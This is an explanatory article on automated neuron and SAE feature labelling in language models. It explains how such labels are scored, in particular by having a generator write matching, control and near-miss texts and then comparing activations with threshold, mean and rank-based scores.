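# Testing neuron explanations by generating inputs the explanation predicts will activate

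## Neuron labels and the two directions of checking them

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe what the internal parts of another respond to. The descriptions, called labels or explanations, are short phrases such as "days of the week" or "misspelled words". Each label is a guess based on examples and can be wrong. A single model may have hundreds of thousands of parts to label, too many to check by hand, so language models also do most of the checking. Most checks start from existing text and test whether the label predicts the model's internal activity on it. The generation test works in the other direction, starting from the label. A language model writes new text that fits the label, and researchers see whether the part becomes active.

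### Neurons and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current models, each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. Neurons are the units inside the MLP block. Each neuron has one numerical value at each token, called its activation. It "fires" when its activation passes a threshold that the researcher has set. GPT-2 XL, the model on which much of this work began, has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons in each, or 307,200 in all (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023, *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*). The subject model is the one whose neurons are being studied, as distinct from the models that write and check the labels.

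Researchers repeatedly found neurons that seemed to respond to several unrelated kinds of input, which makes labelling difficult as well as laborious. The most famous example, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and the leading explanation for them was superposition, in which a network with more concepts to represent than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. A short label for a polysemantic neuron will be either incomplete or vague.

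Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were the field's answer. An SAE is a second network that rewrites the subject model's activity as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, set out the usual form. If $x$ is the subject model's activity at some layer and token, the encoder computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}),$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and the decoder rebuilds the original as $\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$. Training rewards a close reconstruction and penalises the use of many non-zero entries in $f$. The list $f$ is much longer than $x$, commonly 16,384 to 262,144 entries, yet typically fewer than 1% of them are non-zero on a given input. Each entry is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction in the model's activity. One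 feature might fire on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", another on "freind" and "recieve". The hope was that a feature, unlike a neuron, would stand for a single concept and so deserve a single label.

Researchers again dispute whether neurons needed this treatment. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, if a neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This last result is of limited help to a labeller,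 because most labels describe what makes a neuron fire rather than what it adds to the output. One of Shone and Dunlap's neurons adds the name "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, but its existing automated label does not mention John. The dispute matters little for the tests themselves, because a neuron and a feature both yield one number per token, so the same procedures apply to either.

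### From passages to a label

The standard way of writing labels comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), in which a team at OpenAI had GPT-4 label every neuron in GPT-2 XL. As Lee and colleagues describe the procedure, the team ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from GPT-2 XL's training data through the model and recorded every neuron's activation at every token. For each neuron, they kept the five excerpts with the highest single activations. They gave these to GPT-4 as a list of tokens with the activation beside each, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of the pattern. The team then scored each description.

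Suppose the five excerpts for a feature all come from shop notices, such as "Open Monday to Friday, 9 to 5" and "Closed Sundays", with high activations on the names of the days. The explainer sees only these excerpts and reasonably labels the feature "days of the week". But "days of the week in opening hours" fits the excerpts equally well, so they can't show which label is right.

Later pipelines vary the passages they show the explainer. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, show it 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens emphasised in the text. They found that passages from the very top of the activation range tend to produce specific labels that miss the feature's weaker firings, while passages drawn evenly from every tenth of the range can produce labels too broad to mean much. The choice of passages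 therefore makes one of these errors more likely before the label is scored.

Many of the results are published on Neuronpedia, a public website where each feature has a page showing its label, its scores and the passages on which it fires. Visitors can also search the labels. Neuronpedia's update notes up to April 2026 list Llama 3.3 70B, gpt-oss-20b and the SAE collection Gemma Scope 2 among its additions. Anyone who looks up what a feature "means" is probably reading a label of this kind, usually one that no human has checked.

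### Scores that start from existing text

Bills and colleagues scored their labels by simulation. A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, received the label and a passage but not the activations, and predicted the neuron's activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted values $\hat{a}$ and the true values $a$, taken over all tokens of all passages together:

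$$r = \frac{\sum (a-\bar{a})(\hat{a}-\bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum (a-\bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum (\hat{a}-\bar{\hat{a}})^2}}.$$

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the neuron's activations, and a score of 0 means that the two have no linear relation. The score does not depend on the scale of the predictions, so the simulator does not have to match the actual size of the activations.

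Neurons fire rarely, so a handful of random passages may contain no activations to predict. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual remedy, a "top-and-random" set of five passages with very high activations and five random ones. This set is somewhat biased towards the strongest activations. The OpenAI team also tested the approach by replacing the subject model's real activations with the simulated ones and measuring how much its output changed. This test is stricter but takes a lot of compute, so they mostly relied on the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy, according to Atkinson and Feucht's course notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024).

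OpenAI reported that the vast majority of labels scored poorly, though more than 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8. When Lee and colleagues repeated the exercise on random neurons with a cheaper simulator, GPT-4's labels averaged about 0.12 for each of the five prompt formats used to generate them.

Simulation is also slow, since the simulator must produce a number for every token. In July 2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that simulation scoring cost 4,700 dollars per million features with a small commercial model, compared with 125 dollars for either of two simpler methods, detection and fuzzing. Paulo and colleagues, several of them from EleutherAI, also defend the simpler methods on principle. They argue that because a feature is inactive on almost all text, a label should be judged mainly by whether it separates the passages where the feature fires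 from those where it does not.

In detection, a language model judge reads the label and a few whole passages, then picks those on which the feature should fire. For each feature, EleutherAI used 50 activating passages, five from each tenth of the activation range, and 20 random passages on which the feature was silent. It showed them to the judge five at a time in mixed order. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of activating passages the judge accepts and the share of silent ones it rejects, so guessing earns 0.5. The wording of the prompt has some influence. *DLM-Scope* (2026), a paper on SAEs for a different family of language models, instructs the judge to try "not to be overly specific" in reading the label, which favours broad labels.

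In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the judge decides whether they are the tokens the label describes. In EleutherAI's version, the feature fires somewhere in every passage. Most passages have marks on the tokens where it fires, and the rest have the same average number of marks on tokens where it doesn't. Paulo and colleagues found fuzzing to be the closest of their scores to simulation. They recommend using it together with detection, because a label that names the right tokens but misses the context they need can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection. For example, the label "days of the week" for the shop-notice feature leaves out opening hours. In a passage of opening hours, the label is still enough to tell a mark on "Monday" from a mark on "parking", so the omission doesn't lower its fuzzing score.

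It is unclear how much these scores depend on the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, in which the wrongly marked passages are ones where the feature does not activate. These passages tend to carry more marks than the others. A rule that counts marks without using the label reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, against 0.838 for the language models that had done the scoring. That rule required knowing how many marks the non-activating passages carried, but a simpler one without this information still reached 0.902 against 0.844 on 500 new features. Simulation has a similar weakness. For 400 of the original GPT-2 XL neurons, a predictor given each passage's true average activation, but no information about individual tokens, scored 0.288, while GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160. Real simulators don't have those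 averages, but the comparison shows how much of a top-and-random score could come from only distinguishing passages with high activation from those with low activation. Chen did not find that the shortcuts had put features in the wrong order, and one language-model judge's score did not change when the difference in marks was removed. Still, a fuzzing score of 0.84 on its own is weak evidence that a label is right.

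### Starting from the label

Simulation, detection and fuzzing all take existing passages with recorded activations and have a language model use the label to predict those activations. The generation test instead starts with the label and produces new text to test it. For a feature labelled "days of the week", a language model, the generator, receives the label and writes a sentence to fit it, such as "The parcel should arrive on Thursday if the roads are clear." The researcher runs the sentence through the subject model and reads the feature's activation at each token. If the activation passes the threshold at "Thursday", the label's prediction is correct for a sentence that nobody used to write the label. If it stays below the threshold at every token, the prediction has failed.

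The subject model's activations determine the score directly, so there is no judge that could be influenced by stray cues in the layout of the passages. A language model still has to interpret the label to write the passages, and it can write about anything the label allows.

This freedom is the main reason to expect the test to reveal something new. According to Paulo and colleagues, the activating contexts of an SAE feature make up less than 0.01% of the relevant total. Most randomly drawn passages that don't activate the feature will therefore be unrelated to the label and easy to reject. A random sample contains few passages that fit the label but don't activate the feature, which are the ones that would show that a label is too broad.

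Suppose, for the shop-notice feature, that one passage in 40 mentions a day of the week outside opening hours. A random sample of 20 silent passages will then contain no such passage about six times in ten, and the label "days of the week" can earn a perfect detection score. If the sample contains exactly one and the judge wrongly accepts it, balanced accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.975. A generator given only this label will write sentences that mention days in connection with parcels, birthdays or the weather, and nearly all of them will count against the label because they don't activate the feature.

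EleutherAI gives a real example of this, a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". With the label "the word *stop*", a simulator could mark every "stop" and still achieve a high correlation. According to the credits of the 2023 OpenAI paper that introduced the method, Leo Gao discovered a "don't stop" neuron and was the first to notice that the labels were overly broad. The problem has persisted through several generations of models. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that their labels for neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B let a judge predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron will fire in a passage, but the comparison is with random text, which rarely reveals that a label is too broad. They also tested their labels in the other direction, by writing text to make the neurons fire.

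The reverse direction, generating inputs from the label, also misses some errors. If the label were "*stop* after *don't*", the generator would write sentences with "don't stop" and the feature would fire on all of them, but the test wouldn't show how the feature responds to "won't stop". *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), an audit of the GPT-2 XL labels by Huang and colleagues, treats a label as the claim that a neuron fires on "all and only" the inputs the label describes. Sentences written to fit the label can reveal cases where the neuron should have fired but did not, but finding cases where it fires on text outside the label requires a different sample.

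## Writing the texts: what should fire the neuron and what should not

An early version of the generation test came from a method for labelling parts of a model without looking inside it. In *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023) wanted to label "text modules", which are anything that takes in text and returns a single number. Examples include a neuron, if its activations are averaged over the text, and a statistical model that predicts how strongly a small region of the brain will respond to the text.

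In Summarize and Score (SASC), Singh and colleagues run the three-word sequences of a corpus through the module. They take 30 at random from the 50 with the strongest response and ask GPT-3 for their common theme, which yields five candidate labels. For each candidate, they ask GPT-3 to "generate 10 phrases that are similar to the concept of" the candidate and, in a separate request, ten that are not similar. They run all 20 through the module and choose the candidate with the largest gap between the average responses to the two groups. They also use the size of the gap as a measure of how far to trust the chosen label.

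Most later versions keep this outline. In particular, the request for test phrases contains the label and nothing else. If GPT-3 could also see the three-word sequences, it could copy them, and the module would respond strongly even when the label was bad. (Some researchers do show the generator activating passages, but they are then testing the feature and not the label.)

Two small details affect which labels can pass. SASC converts the phrases to lower case, so a module that responds to capital letters would not activate. It also requests "phrases", although the paper elsewhere describes them as sentences, and a phrase of a few words gives a language model little context.

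The examples from here on use the label "code locking constructs". When several parts of a program run at the same time, a lock, often called a mutex, stops two of them from changing the same data at once. For this label, a generator following SASC's two requests might write "acquire the mutex before writing" as a similar phrase and "a quiet morning by the lake" as a dissimilar one.

### Labels as sets of strings

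Singh and colleagues let GPT-3 decide what counts as similar to a label. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by Huang and colleagues, instead treats a label as standing for a set of strings. The neuron should fire, meaning have an activation above zero, on these strings and no others. For example, the label "years between 2000 and 2003" stands for a set that contains "2000" and "2003" but also "the year before 2002".

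Such a set is infinite, because there is always another way to refer to the same year. An experiment has to replace it with a finite sample, such as the four numbers from 2000 to 2003, and Huang and colleagues stress that exactly which members the sample has is an important experimental detail. Even this label needs some interpretation, since they had to decide that "between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003.

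The explanation "code locking constructs" fits any code that contains a C++ call such as `mutex.lock()`, a Java block that opens with `synchronized (this)`, or a Python block that opens with `with lock:`. Ten samples may cover all three languages, but they may also all be variations on `mutex.lock()`, in which case they provide almost no evidence about Java. EleutherAI warned of the same problem with its "stop" feature, for which a generator might write only "don't stop" and never "won't stop".

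### Listing instances or writing whole texts

Huang and colleagues split the writing into two steps to get a more varied sample. They first asked GPT-3.5 for 20 examples of what the label describes, each one or two words long. They then asked it to write a coherent sentence around each example, mark the example with asterisks, and avoid placing it at the start. The asterisks show where in the sentence to read the activation. Keeping the example away from the start presumably gives the subject model, which processes text from left to right, some context before it reaches the example.

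GPT-3.5 followed these instructions imperfectly. The paper prints one exchange in full, for the label "words expressing appreciation, importance, or overlooking". The list of 20 contains "crucial" twice, and three of the sentences begin with the listed word. The researchers checked the sentences for every label by hand and found more than 95% valid. They removed the invalid and ambiguous ones.

Most of the mistakes involved labels about spelling. A language model receives "answer" as one or two tokens, not as letters, so it can easily misidentify which words begin with "an". For these labels, Huang and colleagues wrote regular expressions, which are short rules for finding patterns of characters in text. A rule for words that begin with "an" always accepts "answer" and rejects "banana". Newer models spell better than GPT-3.5, but a rule still takes less compute and is safer. But rules only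 work for the form of a word. A search for the letters "lock" finds "clock" and "block" and misses `synchronized`, so no simple pattern could define "code locking constructs".

Listing examples first makes them more varied and fixes the place where the neuron should fire, but every example has to fit into one or two words. *FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025) raises this problem with earlier generated test sets, many of which are rigid in form or depend on particular tokens and so suit abstract concepts badly. Nobody can list one-word instances of irony, for example. Labels about code have a related problem. GPT-3.5 could easily list "mutex" and "semaphore", but the second step asks for a coherent sentence, so it would probably write English prose such as "The **mutex** stops two threads from writing at once." A feature that fires only inside source code would not fire on any of the 20 sentences,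 and the label would fail the test even though it describes the feature correctly.

Single words with no surrounding text would be an even worse choice. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents DAFI, an AI agent that writes, tests and revises labels for SAE features. While looking for tokens that activate one feature of Gemma 2 2B, the agent tried 255,994 tokens, nearly the model's whole vocabulary, each on its own. The feature fired on none of them. When the agent put "Despite" before each token, the feature fired on 39, including "flawless" and "reassurance". A test using only single words would have found no input that activates this feature, whatever its label.

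### What the generator is asked for

Several later protocols omit the list and generate complete texts in one step. Their instructions differ enough to produce quite different tests of the same label.

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) have Gemini 1.5 Pro write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. Using so few sentences kept the cost down, since they tested about 12,000 neurons and features, each with several competing labels. In the prompt, they tell Gemini that the label describes a feature of a language model and that the first five sentences should activate it "with high confidence". The sentences should include the label's words, use specific examples, and be "literal interpretations of the explanation, without trying to generalize".

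Puri and colleagues ask for nearly the opposite. Their prompt doesn't mention features or activations. They ask GPT-4o mini to build a database of sequences that represent a concept and to vary their style, tone, context, length and structure. The concept doesn't have to appear explicitly, as long as each sequence relates to it meaningfully. One sample sequence in the prompt contains deliberate typos to show how much the sequences can vary.

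For "code locking constructs", the literal prompt will probably yield lines such as `lock.acquire()` and "The thread takes the lock before it updates the counter." Nearly all of them will contain the word "lock", because the label does, so a feature that responds only to that word will pass. The freer prompt is more likely to produce a `synchronized` block with no "lock" in it, which would expose such a feature. But it could also produce "Two clerks changed the same balance at once, and one of the changes vanished." That sentence describes the problem that locks solve but contains no locking construct, so the feature's failure to fire on it shouldn't count against the label.

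The prompt also states that Gemini need not "include all groups" if it is more confident about some of them. If a label names two unrelated concepts, as the label of a polysemantic neuron should, Gemini may write five sentences about one concept and none about the other, which then goes untested.

The number of texts matters too. A feature that fires on four-fifths of the texts its label covers will fire on all of five independent texts about a third of the time, and on all of twenty only about 1% of the time. Five texts are therefore too few to certify one label, but five per feature are enough to compare methods over thousands of features, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues do, because the chance errors average out.

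These figures assume that the texts are independent, and texts from a single reply rarely are. The repeated "crucial" in GPT-3.5's list is a mild example. Puri and colleagues send 15 separate requests for each label and remove the duplicates. They estimate that this takes about 2,000 tokens of generated text per feature, which costs $0.0012.

### Vague labels

Treating a label as a set only works if it is clear what belongs to the set. Huang and colleagues found two common wordings that leave this unclear. More than 30% of the labels that GPT-4 wrote for GPT-2 XL contain "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". "Related food items" might cover other Italian dishes, the ingredients of a pizza, or both. Other labels name a general concept and then narrow it with "specifically", as in "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". It is unclear whether a neuron with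 this label should fire on a question mark.

The generator can't get clarification of an ambiguous description, so it has to choose a reading, and the score doesn't show which one it chose. If it reads the punctuation label broadly and writes five questions among ten sentences, a neuron that fires only on periods will miss half of them, but the same neuron will fire on all ten if the generator reads the label narrowly and ends them all with periods.

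Labels without these stock phrases can also be vague. "Code locking constructs" is unclear about whether English prose about a mutex counts, or only program code. It is also unclear about semaphores, which control access to shared data in a more general way, and commands that lock a database row. Programmers would disagree about some of these.

Huang and colleagues left ambiguous sentences out of their test sets. This protects a label from an uharitable reading, but it also means that the test doesn't penalize a label for being vague. They also suggest, more radically, writing labels in a restricted form of English with fixed meanings, or in a programming language. Their regular expressions for spelling labels already partly do this, but an equivalent for "irony" would be much harder to find.

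Vagueness may also go unnoticed when one model writes both the label and the texts, as GPT-3 did for Singh and colleagues and DeepSeek-V4-Pro does in DAFI. The model may well read "related to" the way it meant it in the label, so the label passes even though a human reader would take it differently. Gur-Arieh and colleagues partly avoid this by using GPT-4o mini to write the labels and Gemini to write the sentences. Liu and colleagues used a second model, GPT-5.6-Sol, to guard against bias in their scores for a feature's effect on the output, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone wrote the texts for testing what activates a feature.

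A label can also be clear but incomplete. Puri and colleagues describe a feature that fires on the expression "under someone's belt" but is labeled "belt". Given only that label, a generator will write about leather belts and seat belts, and the feature will not fire. The resulting low score is fair, because anyone who relied on the label would make the same mistake.

### Neutral and random control texts

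Control texts test whether a neuron also fires on text that doesn't fit its label, and the protocols differ most in their controls.

| Protocol | Generator | Matching texts per label | Control texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | GPT-3 | 10 phrases | 10 dissimilar phrases from the generator |
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 20 listed examples, each put into a sentence | None generated; separate corpus search for text that activates the neuron |
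| EleutherAI | Llama 3 70B | 10 texts | None |
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 sentences | 5 unrelated sentences from the generator |
| Puri and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | Results of 15 requests, without duplicates | About 5.4 million sentences of existing text |
| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Probably 5 texts | Probably 5 near-miss texts from the generator |

The figures for Liu and colleagues are inferred from their results. Their averages over 50 features are all multiples of 1/250, which fits five texts of each kind per feature.

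The simplest controls are neutral sentences from the same generator. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ask for sentences "completely unrelated" to the label, so for the locking feature Gemini might write "The soup needs another ten minutes on a low heat." Sentences like this will show that the label is wrong if the neuron fires on full stops, on the first word of a text, or on most English prose. They will miss the error if the neuron fires on all program code or on the word "lock" in any sense, because it would still activate on `mutex.lock()` and not on the soup sentence, as the label predicts.

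Puri and colleagues raise a different objection, that telling a generator to avoid a concept is like telling someone not to think about pink elephants. The label is in the generator's prompt, so the concept may appear in the text anyway, for instance as "Nobody needs a mutex to bake bread." The locking feature may then fire on "mutex" in a control text, which lowers the score of a correct label. The risk is probably greater in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' protocol, because Gemini writes both groups of texts in a single reply and the activating group comes first in the prompt. Singh and colleagues had already warned in a footnote that badly written controls can bias the score, and they suggested taking neutral text from a general corpus instead.

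Puri and colleagues take their control sentences from the test portion of the Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. They first remove duplicates, sentences of extreme length, and those made up only of numbers or symbols. The same 5.4 million sentences serve as controls for every label, and no generator can distort them. These sentences also show how the neuron behaves on ordinary text. A neuron that responds to locking code but also to a dozen common words will fire on many of them, whereas five control sentences about soup and gardens could easily contain none of those words.

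Some of the random sentences will contain the concept itself, which does little harm in so large a set. But the size of the set also hides useful exceptions. If one sentence in 10,000 mentioned the lock on a door, the 5.4 million would include about 540 such sentences. A neuron that responds to the word "lock" could fire on all of them and its score would hardly change, because it would still be silent on the other 99.99% of the controls. Random controls also differ from the matching texts in origin as well as content, since people wrote most of the controls and a language model wrote the matching texts.

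### Close negatives

One remedy is to look for existing sentences that resemble what the feature responds to. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) use similarity to find close negative sentences, which are better at proving overly broad labels wrong. EleutherAI had tried a related method a year earlier, looking for counterexamples to a label by using features whose directions in the model's activity lie close to that of the feature under test. It put the results in an appendix because the method did not properly account for features that fire together.

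A negative in this sense is a sentence that does not activate the feature, whether or not it fits the label. The control texts in the generation test are instead chosen because, according to the label, they should not activate the feature, and the activations then show whether the label was right. Negatives can therefore reveal that a label is too broad, while control texts can reveal that it is too narrow.

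Suppose the feature labelled "code locking constructs" fires only on mutex calls in C++. A Java method with a `synchronized` block is then a close negative. It resembles the activating passages and fits the label, but the feature doesn't fire on it, so the label is too broad. A generator might have written the same method as a matching text, but only if it happened to produce a Java example. A similarity search can find such a method only if the corpus contains one.

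Suppose the feature fires on the word "lock" wherever it occurs. "The lock on the shed had rusted shut" can't be a close negative, because the feature fires on it. To find out that the feature is broader than its label, one needs sentences chosen only for falling just outside the label, whether or not the feature fires on them.

### Near-miss texts

Liu and colleagues have the generator, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, write both matching texts and "boundary prompts", which are close in meaning to the label but outside its scope. They credit Ma and colleagues with the idea, but in their own version the label determines which texts count as negatives.

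For the locking feature, a good set of near-misses would vary one thing at a time:

- "The lock on the shed had rusted shut" keeps the word and removes the code.
- `thread.start()` keeps the setting, a program that does several things at once, and removes the lock.
- `package-lock.json`, the name of a file that records which versions of other software a program uses, keeps both the word and the setting but has nothing to do with protecting shared data.

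If the feature fires on the shed, it probably responds to the word. If it fires on `thread.start()`, the label should probably mention concurrent code in general, or code of any kind. Testing an ordinary line such as `print(total)` would help decide which. Neutral sentences about soup could not have distinguished the label's explanation from any of these alternatives.

Huang and colleagues had already built some near-misses by editing matching sentences. For a neuron labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", they replaced each adjective with its opposite, so "The pandemic had a negligible impact on the economy" became a sentence about a "drastic impact". Because the rest of the sentence stayed the same, any difference in activation could come only from the swapped word. The neuron responded about as strongly to big changes as to small ones.

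However, opposites are not always available, and they don't always fall outside the label. Some of the edited sentences needed more than one change to make sense. In one, the news of an accident "didn't affect the whole community" before the edit and "saddened" it afterward. For the locking label, the opposite of `mutex.lock()` is `mutex.unlock()`, which is also a locking construct.

Near-misses don't test whether a neuron also fires on text unrelated to its label. One neuron in the audit by Huang and colleagues was labeled "days of the week" but also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on". A generator asked for near-misses to "days of the week" would not produce sentences about Facebook. Huang and colleagues found the pattern by searching a corpus for text that activates the neuron. Random controls might have contained a few such sentences, but too few to change the average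 much. A thorough test would therefore use both near-misses and a large sample of ordinary text, and would report the two results separately because a combined average would mostly reflect the ordinary text.

Near-misses are also the hardest texts to write. When EleutherAI described its generation test in July 2024, it considered asking a model for counterexamples but did not try it, saying that models were not good at consistently writing negations, or texts that almost contain a concept. A near-miss has to come close to the label without matching it. A generator asked for everyday uses of "lock" may write "The app locks the record while someone is editing it", which many programmers would accept as a locking construct. If the feature fires, the test wrongly counts an error against the label. If the generator avoids this risk by writing about a garden gate, it only produces another neutral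 text. Neutral texts rarely have this problem, because most sentences are unrelated to any given label.

Generators have improved a great deal since then, and by September 2026 Liu and colleagues could treat boundary texts as a routine part of the test. They also make these texts easier to write by asking for labels with explicit exclusions. A label such as "locking constructs in program code, but not physical locks" practically supplies the first near-miss. But the same model writes both the exclusions and the texts, so the near-misses may be mostly cases it had already accounted for when it wrote the label. A near-miss that the label does not mention, such as `package-lock.json`, would be a harder test. If a label leaves its boundary open, as this one does for semaphores, even a perfect generator could not determine whether a text about them belongs with the matching texts or with the near-misses.

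## Reading the activations and computing a score

A feature has one activation value per token, so a 25-token sentence yields 25 values. The scoring rules require one number per text, and most protocols use the largest value. The usual reason, given by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, is that a feature can reasonably fire strongly on one token and not at all on the others. For example, a locking feature may fire only on "lock" in `with lock:`.

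Averaging the activations, as Singh and colleagues do to get a single output from a neuron, makes the score depend heavily on the length of the text. Suppose a feature responds to the same thing in a five-token phrase and a fifty-token paragraph, reaching 6 on one token and 0 everywhere else. Its maximum is 6 in both, but its average is 1.2 in the phrase and 0.12 in the paragraph.

### What the maximum hides

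The maximum activation over a sentence doesn't show which word produced it. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* includes a GPT-2 XL neuron labeled "reflexive pronouns related to people or entities". The neuron fires on "themselves" in "They blamed themselves for the failure" but not on "herself" in "She prepared herself for the interview". In a sentence about a doorknob, it also fires on a word that isn't a reflexive pronoun. If a generator wrote "She fixed the doorknob herself", the neuron might fire on "doorknob" but not on "herself", and a score based on the maximum would still be a success for the label.

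Huang and colleagues avoid this by taking the maximum only over the tokens in the phrase GPT-3.5 marked with asterisks. Protocols that generate whole texts have no marked phrase, but they can at least store the token with the highest activation so someone can check whether the label covers it.

Looking only at the marked phrase has a drawback too, because features don't always fire where a reader would expect. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents an AI agent that writes labels and tests them on new text. One of the agent's labels describes a Gemma 2 2B feature for "sudden" and "suddenly" that also fires on the comma and the "was" in "Suddenly, there was". A feature for a longer expression can't fire until the model has processed enough of the expression to recognise it, which may be a token or two after the phrase ends.

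Length also affects the maximum, since every extra token is another chance to fire. A neuron that is above zero on 5% of all tokens, regardless of their meaning, will be above zero somewhere in 40% of ten-token texts and 72% of 25-token texts. The control sentences that Puri and colleagues took from the Pile average about 25 tokens. If a generator writes ten-token phrases, such a neuron will fire more often on the controls than on the matching texts only because the controls are longer. This matters much less for SAE features because they fire so rarely.

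Label length may matter for a similar reason. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that their long, detailed labels did better on the generation test than more concise ones, and they suspect that a longer label gives the generator more chances to produce an activating token. If so, taking the maximum favors labels that list many possibilities, even when only one of them is right.

### Counting the texts that fire

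The simplest score is the share of matching texts on which the feature fires. If $P$ is the set of matching texts and $a(x)$ is the maximum activation on text $x$, the share is

$$S = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} \mathbf{1}[a(x) > \tau],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, and $\tau$ is the threshold for firing.

Suppose a feature is labelled "code locking constructs" and its highest activation anywhere in a corpus is 8. Ten texts that match the label have maximum activations of 6.1, 5.0, 4.4, 3.2, 1.1, 0.6, 0.3, 0, 0 and 0. Of ten neutral controls, nine have a maximum of 0 and one has a maximum of 0.8.

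Huang and colleagues set $\tau$ to zero, so any positive activation counts, and the label scores 7 out of 10. EleutherAI's test, which counts the generated texts that activate the feature, seems to work the same way. Han and colleagues set $\tau$ to half of the highest activation in the feature's ten strongest corpus passages. In this example $\tau$ is 4, and the label scores 3 out of 10.

The lower threshold tests whether the feature is active at all. The higher one is useful because SAE features often fire weakly on text that is only loosely connected to what makes them fire strongly, so a label whose generated inputs produce only weak activations has probably missed the main pattern. The two results are more informative together than either is alone. Here, they show that inputs generated from the label usually activate the feature but seldom bring it near full strength.

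A cutoff of zero also means different things for different SAEs, because they differ in which activations they set to zero. The Gemma Scope SAEs use JumpReLU, which sets every value below a learned threshold to zero, so any nonzero activation has already passed that threshold. Others, such as Llama Scope, keep only a fixed number of the largest activations at each token. In these SAEs, a feature can be zero because the text is unrelated to it or because enough other features were stronger.

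The half-maximum rule has a different weakness in that a single passage determines the threshold. Han and colleagues take their passages from Neuronpedia, whose pages for the Gemma 2 2B features are based on 36,864 passages of 128 tokens each, according to Liu and colleagues. Adding passages can raise the maximum but not lower it. If the locking feature reached 12.5 on one odd new passage, the threshold would rise to 6.25 and the score would fall from 3 out of 10 to 0, even though the label and test texts stayed the same. A high percentile of the feature's non-zero activations would be a steadier reference point than the maximum.

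### Comparing matching texts with controls

Shares of this kind ignore the controls. A neuron that fires on every text would score 10 out of 10 under the zero threshold with any label at all. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore compare averages. A label passes if

$$\bar{m}_{\text{activating}} > \bar{m}_{\text{neutral}},$$

where the two sides are the mean maxima of the matching and the neutral texts. For the locking feature these are 2.07 and 0.08, so the label passes.

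The explanation would have passed even if nine of the matching texts had given 0 and the tenth 0.9, because their mean would have been 0.09, still above 0.08. The authors acknowledge that a pass-or-fail rule may oversimplify how features behave. They used it to find trends across models and methods.

The rule is also easier to pass on some units than on others. Many neurons have a non-zero value on nearly every token, so the two means almost never tie, and an irrelevant label passes about half the time. An SAE feature with an irrelevant label is usually at zero on all the texts, so the means tie and the label fails. A pass rate of 60% is therefore barely better than chance for these neurons but well above chance for SAE features.

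Puri and colleagues use ranks in place of means, in a score they call Clarity. They pair every matching text with every control and count how often the matching text has the higher activation. If $A_c$ holds the activations on matching texts and $A_n$ those on controls, Clarity is the absolute value of a Gini coefficient:

$$G_{\text{abs}} = \left|\,2\cdot\frac{\sum_{a_c \in A_c}\sum_{a_n \in A_n}\mathbf{1}[a_c > a_n]}{|A_c|\,|A_n|} - 1\,\right|.$$

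A value of 1 means the activations separate the two groups perfectly, and 0 means they don't separate them at all. Because the score depends only on the order of the activations, one very large activation can't produce a high score on its own, as it can when the score compares means.

For the locking feature, comparing each of the ten matching texts with each of the ten controls gives 100 pairs. The five highest matching texts beat all ten controls, for 50 wins. The texts at 0.6 and 0.3 beat the nine controls with zero activation but lose to the one at 0.8, which adds 18 wins. The three matching texts with zero activation win no pairs, so the total is 68 wins and the score is 0.36. But 27 of the 32 pairs without a win are ties between two zeros. Rank statistics usually count a tie as half a win, which gives 81.5 wins and a score of 0.63.

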